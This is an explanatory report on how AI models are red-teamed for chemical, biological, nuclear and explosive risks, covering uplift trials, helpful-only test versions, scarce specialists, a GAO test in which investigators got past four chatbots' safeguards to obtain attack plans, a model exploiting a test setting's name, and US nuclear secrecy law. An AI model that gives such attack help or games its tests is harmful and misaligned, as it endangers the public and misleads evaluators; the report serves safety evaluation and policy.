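# Testing AI models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks: specialists, secrecy and the law

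## What CBRNE red-teaming is and how a test runs

Governments and emergency services use the abbreviation CBRNE for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, or CBRN when they leave out explosives. Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find out whether they could help someone make or use such a weapon, and the American and British governments run tests too. Much of this work is called red-teaming, a term from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. In CBRNE red-teaming, people try to get harmful help from a model to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work.

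Testers mostly want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could do with other available sources, such as a search engine, a textbook or a colleague. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

How much uplift is possible depends on the obstacles an attacker faces. Material is the main obstacle for nuclear and radiological weapons, because a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium of a kind that states guard closely and a radiological weapon needs a strong radioactive source. Nuclear design also takes scarce knowledge. For biological weapons, the obstacle is mostly laboratory skill. Chemical weapons take controlled ingredients and the skill to produce and handle the result. For explosives, the main obstacle is the controls on ingredients, since much of the knowledge is public. A chatbot can supply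 knowledge and perhaps make up for some missing skill, but it cannot supply the materials.

Public testing leans heavily towards biology, so most of what outsiders can learn about how a test runs comes from that field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for the flagship model the company released in September, has a single category for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI says it prioritises biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, the sections on chemical risks, on radiological and nuclear risks, and on biological evaluations all begin on the same page, but the biological section continues for at least nine more.

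### Red-teaming and three other kinds of test

A developer usually runs several kinds of test side by side, and people outside the field tend to call all of them red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, listed benchmarking, red-teaming exercises and controlled studies as separate methods in its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), a submission to the US government. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 also has separate entries for automated evaluations, uplift trials and expert red-teaming.

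The cheapest method is a question set that a computer scores. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 virologists. Such scores make models easy to compare, but they don't measure whether a would-be attacker could use the answers. They can also be wrong for reasons that nobody notices at first. OpenAI is retiring a test on protein binding partly because some interim versions of the model worked out that each problem had exactly one right answer; the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true".

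A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary sources, set both the same task and compare the results. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, includes figures from a trial in which the task was a virology protocol. Protocols had an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and none was complete. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that a difference of about one failure means little. Trials in a real laboratory are even slower, but developers give them more weight. OpenAI, for example, notes that further laboratory studies could overturn its conclusion about Astra.

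Tests of safeguards alone check whether the model, or the filter around it, blocks harmful requests. They do not measure whether an answer would have helped anyone. One example is OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which other AI models generated. The terminology is inconsistent here. In *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), OpenAI described the UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards as "red-teaming", which fits because people were trying to get past them.

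Red-teaming for capability is distinctive because a person with relevant knowledge works with the model, follows up on its answers, and judges whether they would get anyone closer to a weapon. Such judgements can be the main basis for a decision. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's risk determination for Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on the model's failures in expert and non-expert red-teaming. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for the most serious biological threshold since May 2026.

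### A test campaign from start to finish

A campaign begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what, and what stops them now. OpenAI uses two. Its "High" threshold covers a model that helps a novice create a known severe threat. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes nearly the same distinction, using CB-1 for capabilities related to synthesizing non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

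Next the testers choose tasks. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to identify the technical bottlenecks in each threat scenario, then test whether the model removes or reduces them. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice's main bottleneck is hands-on laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice and seldom write down. It therefore asked scientists to transcribe procedures they had used, plant errors in them and describe the failed result. This produced 156 questions on 52 protocols, none of them available online.

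OpenAI used proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills, to test whether a model could help with the expert's bottleneck of designing something new. In one, the model receives daily data from a 30-day experiment on viruses that infect bacteria and predicts which mutations will appear next. A survey of 14 outside experts helped set the pass mark for this and two other new tasks, and OpenAI concedes that setting it was difficult. The proxy tasks also differ from the real work. OpenAI describes one of its protein tasks as more constrained than open-ended design and argues that a low score may therefore indicate limited capability, but a high score would be harder to interpret.

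The testers then need access to a suitable version of the model. The public version refuses many of their questions, so they can't see what information it could provide. Developers therefore prepare a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, or switch off the filters around the normal one. SecureBio received a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards on.

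How much this matters varies with the task. On the prediction tasks with new data, the helpful-only Astra did slightly better than the normal one in two cases and slightly worse in the third. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI then counted all 16 refusals and evasive answers as successes to get a cautious upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. In its own tests, SecureBio drops refused questions and scores the rest, which would give Astra about 86% here. Both methods put Astra above the expert baseline, so a reader who compares two models' scores needs to know how each tester handled refusals.

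Questioning can take an afternoon or several days. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had participants work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are the participants' own estimates of uplift, which can be wrong.

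Specialists grade the model's output because telling a workable plan from a merely plausible one takes expertise. The graders of the Mythos 5.2 exercise estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at literature review and computation but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. SecureBio's results with Astra were similarly mixed. One answer, on a task about evading screening, was the first to earn full credit on both grading criteria, but SecureBio's experts raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability and did not determine whether it would be feasible in practice.

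The developer then decides whether to release the model and, usually, which safeguards it needs. Astra passed the indicative mark on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold (two of them may now be too easy to tell models apart) and on none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI released it with the safeguards for High. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 and released it with expanded biological safeguards. A developer may also apply stronger safeguards because it is unsure of a model's risk. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company could not rule out uplift at its level of concern and released the model under that level's stricter safeguards.

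A company can also sell the same model in two versions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, and organisations can apply for access to the more permissive Mythos.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. The complaint seems fair. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by setting numerical marks, but it calls those marks preliminary and retires tests as models outgrow them, so it also relies on judgement.

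The last step is the report, usually a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological question sets, including how they ran them and how the results informed decisions. A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares that standard with three of the more detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

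### What a test leaves behind

Every step of a test uses or produces documents and data, referred to here as "test material". The legal questions about secrecy, export and possession apply more to this material than to the act of testing.

| Step | Test material |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | Attack scenarios, lists of bottlenecks, notes from interviews with experts |
| Choice of tasks | Questions and reference answers, laboratory protocols, unpublished experimental data, pass marks |
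| Access | Records of who used which version of the model, and with which safeguards off |
| Questioning | Prompts, model answers, full transcripts, participants' plans and notes |
| Grading | Grading guides, scores, experts' written comments |
| Release decision | Internal risk assessments, with the evidence behind them |
| Report | The public system card, drafts, any fuller version for a government or an outside reviewer |

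The experts' comments need careful handling. If a model's answer is harmless because it is wrong, a specialist's note on exactly why it would fail amounts to a correction.

That is an information hazard, the risk that true information causes harm when it spreads. Information doesn't have to be classified to pose this risk, and a grader can create an information hazard entirely from published sources. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about attention hazards, where a publication points people to a danger they might have overlooked. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it promises to publish material there only after domain experts have reviewed it.

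Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people whom it has cleared and who need it for their work. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive such information up to a stated level, but the person still needs a work reason to see each file. In the United States, nuclear weapons data has its own legal category, Restricted Data. A model's answer can be hazardous without being classified, and it can come close to classified information without anyone at the company being able to tell.

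### Who takes part

The developer owns the model, pays for most of the testing and decides on its release. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio run tests for it, often under contract. University specialists write questions, lend unpublished data, or act as red-teamers or graders. National laboratories are government research centres. Some American ones work on nuclear weapons and employ people with the knowledge and security clearance to judge answers about them. Government institutes test models for the state. The main ones in this report are CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

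OpenAI's account of the biological tests on GPT-6 Astra lists SecureBio as the outside evaluator. Others contributed without testing the model themselves: an academic group and the company Velocity Bio supplied unpublished measurements, Dyno Therapeutics developed one of the design tests, and Gryphon Scientific helped write the tacit-knowledge questions. UK AISI also examined whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning, but that work provides no evidence about biological risk.

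It is harder to say who tested the latest Claude models for weapons risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested that model before release. Help Net Security lists the same two and UK AISI for Mythos 5.2. Both lists cover the release as a whole. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes them, concern the automation of AI research, so its listing isn't evidence of chemical or biological testing. The clearest evidence of specialist involvement is in the two-scenario exercise, where a team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report.

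Government involvement in this kind of test is easier to document for slightly older models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists red-teaming with CAISI among its biological results, and OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating the chemical and biological capabilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year.

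## What specialists contribute and why they are scarce

AI companies employ many scientists, yet they still bring in outsiders to test their models for weapons risks. The usual argument is that companies cannot do this testing alone because judging whether an answer is dangerous takes knowledge that published text does not contain. On this argument, few people have that knowledge, and many of them work for governments or must keep government secrets.

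The argument works well for nuclear weapons, partly for biology and chemistry, and poorly for explosives.

### Knowledge that people do not write down

Even people willing to share tacit knowledge often can't put all of it into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser from Canada. None got a laser working from published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. Some scientists held things back from rivals, but even the helpful ones didn't always know which details mattered.

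Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that design depends heavily on judgement that older designers pass on to younger ones, and that if a generation retired without passing it on, its successors would have to reinvent part of the work.

Virologists make similar claims about their own field. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, compares a virus to a Swiss watch and doubts that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. His comments appeared in The New York Times investigation *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), which drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations shared by scientists.

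A grader without laboratory experience can check a model's answer against the literature, but the model was trained on that literature too. If published papers leave out the step that usually goes wrong, the answer probably will as well, and the grader won't notice. The grader can also dismiss an odd-looking shortcut that an experienced scientist would recognise as sound.

SecureBio's virology test covers practical laboratory problems, and The New York Times reports that ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored over twice the virologists' average. Chatbots have no hands-on laboratory experience, so either a model can learn a good deal of practical know-how from written sources or the questions don't measure that know-how very well.

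I suspect both explanations are partly right, and some evidence supports the second. The newspaper also describes research, including a study backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but were not very useful for the full range of work needed to make a virus. The claim about unwritten knowledge is therefore better supported for physical work than for troubleshooting on paper.

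### The specialist's part in a test

Specialists first choose what to test, and their choice depends on their experience. OpenAI's biological tests concentrate on laboratory work. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work in a high-security American laboratory, told The New York Times that experienced attackers often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. He thought some of the logistical advice in the transcripts could help skilled biologists refine a plan. A test based on his view would include different tasks from one based on the mistakes a novice makes in the laboratory.

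Specialists can also notice dangers they had not planned to ask about. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. The chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resistant to treatment, then described an attack. Relman said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A fixed list of questions would have been little use here, because the chatbot produced the worrying information without being asked for it.

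Grading can be slow because the grader has to find the errors in a response and then decide which would stop an attacker and which would cause only a few days' delay. A scientist in the American Midwest, who asked the newspaper not to name him, requested a protocol for a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and Google's Deep Research tool produced 8,000 words. He judged that the response was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

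Finally, specialists help interpret the results. A score of 60% can't be used to judge danger until someone has decided what a dangerous score would be, which is why OpenAI consulted outside experts on its pass marks. Specialists can also point out that saving time doesn't guarantee a workable plan, as the graders of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 exercise did.

The company decides what to do with this advice. Relman said the developer added some safeguards after his test, but that he considered them insufficient. He could not name the developer because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said Anthropic changed Claude's filters to block discussion of one agricultural threat. He told the newspaper: "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix."

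### How much expert time the tests have used

The early tests were fairly small. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) reports that Anthropic spent more than 150 hours (about four weeks of full-time work for one person) with biosecurity specialists who tried to get harmful biological information from its models. The specialists found that the models sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic concluded that the added risk was probably small but growing quickly. This conclusion relied on the specialists' judgement because the exercise had no comparison group.

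Two studies in early 2024 used comparison groups. The larger, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Each person worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4, on tasks covering the stages of making a biological weapon. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

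OpenAI considered these gains too small to be conclusive. It is also hard to tell whether experts really benefit more than students, because only the experts received a version of GPT-4 that would answer risky questions.

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest ran the other study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), for RAND, an American research institute. Teams of three planned a fictional biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. They had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Specialists then scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference in scores between teams with and without a model.

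Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and both graded written work rather than laboratory work. Their results were reasonable evidence about chatbots in 2023 but are weak evidence about current ones. Later tests, including Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and its virology trial with Mythos Preview, gave more cause for concern.

Recent exercises can take more time than earlier ones. If every participant in both Mythos 5.2 scenarios had worked for 16 hours, the total would be 512 hours excluding grading, more than three times what Anthropic reported in 2023. A large company can afford that much time, but it is harder to find suitable people at short notice, and then again for the next model. In 2026 alone, Anthropic needed weapons-risk assessments for at least Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

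### Where the specialists work

In biology, many of the relevant specialists work in universities, hospitals and private firms. The New York Times describes Relman as part of a "small group" of experts whom AI companies have enlisted, but the size of that group doesn't show how many people are qualified. The newspaper found seven experts in virology and biosecurity to read its transcripts, and SecureBio recruited several times as many virologists for its baseline.

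It is hard to find people who know virology, have thought seriously about how attackers work and are willing to test chatbots under a confidentiality agreement, so the same names keep coming up. In 2023, a colleague of Esvelt's took a box of test tubes to a White House meeting. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, which Esvelt had chosen with ChatGPT's help. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector.

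Casagrande founded Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that worked on Anthropic's 2023 exercise and helped OpenAI design its 2024 study. Gryphon also helped write the tacit-knowledge questions that OpenAI gave Astra. Its experience is a good reason to hire it, but if its specialists overlook a risk, several companies' tests may miss it too.

Chemistry has a smaller pool of specialists, because few chemists have worked with chemical weapons. Most of those who have are in defence laboratories, such as Porton Down in Britain, or have served as inspectors for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. The organisation normally limits its staff to about seven years' service, so some former inspectors become available. But the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023, so fewer Americans will now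 gain experience of handling chemical weapons.

The shortage of specialists is clearest for nuclear weapons. The people who understand how to design them work, or used to work, in a handful of government programmes, and secrecy law covers much of what they know. Anthropic has tested its models' nuclear knowledge in partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Expertise relevant to radiological weapons is easier to find, because radiation safety specialists in hospitals, universities and industry know a good deal about strong radioactive sources, and most don't need a security clearance for their jobs.

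Explosives specialists are the easiest to find. The United States has several hundred public bomb squads, and the armed forces train their own bomb technicians. Mining and demolition companies also employ people who use explosives every day, though these workers have less experience with improvised devices.

Government experience doesn't necessarily stop a specialist from helping a company. Kuhn, Palacios and Casagrande all have government or United Nations experience and have contributed to the public discussion of AI and biological weapons. More such people may be available now. The New York Times reported that several leading biosecurity experts left the US executive branch in 2025 without being replaced, and that federal budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half. A White House official replied that staff at the National Security Council and several agencies were still working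 on biodefence. If companies hire the people who left, they will gain expertise that the government may later need for checking the companies' tests. Companies that want to hire foreign specialists also have to consider export controls, which can restrict which nationalities may see some test material.

### A test that a bomb squad commander could check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, has provided the best counterexample to the claim that experts are scarce. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards on all four platforms responded at some point, but the investigators got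 past them.

The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots a scenario involving explosives and the other two a scenario involving the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said investigators showed the explosives results to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that, according to Walsh, experts also confirmed the grid attack would have an effect.

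A bomb squad commander usually works for a government, so this person fits the argument's description of a specialist with government ties. GAO still got an answer, and nothing in Walsh's account suggests that this took a long search or elaborate secrecy arrangements. Being a government body may have helped GAO, but a company could surely find a retired bomb technician to answer the same question.

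The commander's answer has limits, because it is easier to judge that a device would explode than to judge whether someone could obtain the ingredients, assemble it without an accident and avoid arrest. GAO checked only what it could check safely. It called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that an attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists some errors, including an inaccurate map and a wrong date for an event. Walsh told Cybernews that the explosives material contained no invented information, so he evidently thought these errors were less serious or belonged to the grid plans.

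The test also didn't measure uplift. Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline without a chatbot, and the objection seems right to me. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says the chatbots turned it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Yet IBTimes UK reports that GAO, in its response to Anthropic, said measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. GAO measured how long the work took with chatbots, but not how long it would have taken without them. A bomb squad commander can't supply that comparison. GAO would have needed a second group of investigators working on the same scenarios with a search engine.

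OpenAI raised a related problem, arguing that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack, and pointed to its description of its methods. That answer is probably good enough for a test of safeguards, but it isn't enough for a test of uplift, because a skilled investigator can turn a mediocre answer from the model into a good plan.

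OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 responses with GPT-6 Astra and found more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified that result.

GAO's test shows that a useful explosives check doesn't require a rare expert. The test did not establish how much the chatbots added, and having more explosives experts would not have changed that.

### Can question sets and automated graders do the job?

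If specialists are hard to find, a company could ask them to write questions and a grading guide once, then have software test every new model. This is quick, treats each model the same way, and exposes fewer people to dangerous answers. It also makes sense if specialists' judgements vary so much that a second one would have graded the same answer differently.

Specialists' answers vary, even on questions with a known answer. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) tested this with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% when the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, even with unrestricted access to the web. Expertise made a large difference, but a single expert's answer was still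 rather unreliable.

Automated graders can apply a detailed guide quite well. In *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, a model agreed with doctors on grades about as well as the doctors agreed with one another, although doctors had written and reviewed the grading criteria. Comparable public figures for weapons questions are hard to find, and the medical result may not carry over to a field where graders can't check answers against real outcomes.

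A grading guide also contains only what its writers thought of. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the Astra answer that earned full credit, but an automated grader would simply have awarded the marks. Conversely, a guide written in advance might have given no weight to the part of the chatbot's answer that alarmed Relman.

The New York Times transcripts show how much of the disagreement is about what counts as dangerous. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Google's own biologists concluded that Esvelt's conversations with an earlier version of Gemini contained public information and were not harmful. OpenAI said that a ChatGPT conversation about airborne dispersal did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest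 that its article discloses.)

Some of these statements are compatible. A plan can be realistic, consist entirely of public information and still be useless to a novice. Hanke was judging the quality of the ideas, while Google also considered where the information came from. Kuhn and Palacios were more worried about experienced attackers than amateurs. Some of the apparent disagreement would disappear if every grader had to consider the same attacker and the same alternative sources.

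Other disagreements are about facts. Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a toxin intended to sterilise rodents, and he said that a biologist could adapt it for people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, arguing that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Making the toxin would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but neither side should do that. An automated grader would presumably reproduce the judgements of whichever side it was trained on.

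Question sets are most useful for comparing models over time and for deciding which ones need a closer look. They can replace much routine grading, but someone has to write new questions when the old ones become too easy for models. As models overtake most specialists on written questions, specialists will probably contribute most by judging what would happen in the real world.

### Hiring specialists instead of borrowing them

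Companies can also employ specialists directly. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was recruiting a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives and that OpenAI had a similar job. A copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), says the person will help shape how AI systems handle sensitive information in those fields. The copy appeared on a job board on 28 April, six weeks after Semafor's report, which might mean the post was hard to fill, though job boards often carry old listings.

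Anthropic's requirements for a weapons policy manager show what expertise it thinks it lacks. The Hans India's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Policy Expert After Pentagon Rift Over AI Use* lists a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related subject and five to eight years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. The manager would design tests of the models' capabilities as well as safeguards. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, puts the salary at $245,000 to $285,000 and adds that candidates should know about radiological dispersal devices, or dirty bombs. OpenAI was offering up to $455,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

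More vacancies followed in the summer. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* describes openings at Anthropic for enforcement analysts, including one for radiological and nuclear harms and others covering chemicals and explosives. The analysts' job is to stop people from misusing the models, which is different from testing a model before release, but the same knowledge is useful for both.

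An AI company can hire much of the expertise it needs in chemistry and explosives. Covering chemical weapons, high explosives and dirty bombs is still a lot to ask of one policy manager, and an employee is less independent than an outside tester. Hiring helps much less with nuclear weapons. A former weapons designer who joined an AI company would still owe the government secrecy, and so might be unable to tell the company which of the model's answers were right.

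## Classified information and nuclear weapons data

Two sets of US secrecy rules determine what a former weapons designer may tell an AI company. A presidential order governs most government secrets, including those about chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons data falls under an act of Congress, which may cover even information that no official has ever seen.

### The general system and the nuclear one

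The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules for classifying information. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of federal agencies, still cited it as the governing order in August 2026. Under the order, an official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. The information must also fit one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. One category is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, so the government can classify its own nerve agent research.

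A chatbot's answer about a nerve agent, however dangerous, is normally outside this system because a private company owns the model and no official controls the text. This is less clear when the government pays for the test, because an official could argue that the company produced the answers for the government. Contractors who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A company may therefore have more freedom with chemical and biological results from its own tests than with those from tests under a government contract.

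Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page gives the statutory definition, which has three parts:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

All information on these subjects is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it or moved it to another category. Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" because the definition doesn't mention who discovered or owns the information.

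| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Presidential order, which a later president can replace | Act of Congress |
| Coverage | Government information in eight categories | Information on three nuclear subjects, whatever its origin |
| Start of secrecy | An authorised official decides | Officials presume new information secret until they have reviewed it |
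| End of secrecy | Usually within 25 years, with exceptions | Only when officials declassify it |

The nuclear classification system is less absolute than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information should stay secret. The director considers how widely known it is, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. Detailed weapon designs are presumed secret. Basic physics, general weapon effects and the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium are presumed not to be, so a chatbot can explain fission to a student without revealing classified information.

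These regulations may expire. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for them and some of its other rules. The Department could extend those dates by up to five years at a time. The change was due to take effect on 13 July unless significant objections led the Department to withdraw it. If the regulations expired, the statutory definition and the criminal offences would remain, but companies would lose the published procedure for getting a decision.

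### When passing on nuclear data is a crime

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, a person who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can be imprisoned for life. A person who discloses it with reason to believe it will be used in one of those ways can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Both penalties apply whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully.

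Carelessness alone is not enough for either version of the offence. If an engineer pastes a model's nuclear answer into a bug report, a prosecutor would still have to prove intent or reason to believe, even if the mistake was serious. Acquiring Restricted Data is a separate offence that always requires intent, so a tester doesn't commit it just by reading an unexpected answer.

People who have worked for the government face a stricter rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section, current and former federal employees, members of the armed forces and contractors commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. They need not intend any harm. The section also applies to anyone who conspires to receive the data. A tester who persuades a retired weapons designer to review a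 model's answer privately could therefore expose them both to prosecution.

Prosecutions are rare. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, say this is partly because a trial could reveal more secrets, so agencies prefer administrative penalties. Even when a leak includes Restricted Data, prosecutors often use the Espionage Act instead. In 2008, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish with acting as an agent for Israel; he had shared roughly 150 documents, which included nuclear weapons data. A cleared specialist who says too much to an AI company is probably more likely to lose their clearance than to go to prison, but losing it could still end their career.

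### How public facts can add up to a secret

Both systems allow officials to classify a collection of facts even if every fact in it is public. The general term is classification by compilation. Under the executive order, the collection must reveal a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection must meet the tests for classification.

The Energy Department's rules distinguish two ways this can happen. In association, two or more different facts combine into a classified statement. In compilation, in the narrow sense, a large number of often similar items becomes more valuable because of how they were selected or arranged, or because the set is complete.

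Suppose a model answers a broad question about nuclear weapons by combining facts from an old physics paper, a museum website and a reactor manual. If the facts together explain something the government keeps secret, an official could classify the answer by association. If the model sorted hundreds of published measurements by how useful they were to a weapons designer, an official could classify the list by compilation, because much of its value would come from the sorting.

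People use language models to gather and sort information, work that search engines mostly leave to the reader. A test for nuclear secrets therefore has to check more than whether each sentence in an answer is already public.

The same rule could apply to a company's own test material. Each question in a set of 500 nuclear questions might contain nothing secret, but the complete set, with reference answers and notes on common errors, could show which problems are hardest for a weapons programme. The company would find it difficult to judge this itself. Officials make such decisions using classification guides, which list what is secret, and even the unclassified guides are available only to people who need them for their work.

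### What a cleared reviewer may say

The Energy Department has long had a "no comment" rule for people with access to nuclear secrets. If Restricted Data, or material they suspect is Restricted Data, appears in the open literature, they must not confirm or expand on its technical accuracy or whether it is classified. An earlier version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), referred only to classified information in the public domain.

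Nuclear information does not become unclassified just because it has been published, and a comment from someone with clearance can make a leak worse by revealing which part is correct. If ten websites publish ten different values for a secret quantity and a cleared physicist points out that nine are wrong, anyone can identify the correct value, even though the physicist never stated it.

Grading a model's answers creates the same problem on a larger scale. A tester can produce hundreds of variations in an afternoon, and if a specialist marked each one out of ten, the tester could use the marks to work towards the right answer. Even if the specialist only said which answers were wrong, the tester could rule those out.

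Commenting only on harmless answers doesn't work either. If a specialist corrects mistakes about reactor history but says nothing about one paragraph, the silence suggests that paragraph is important. The safest policy is for the specialist to decline whole categories of question, even when the model's answer is nonsense.

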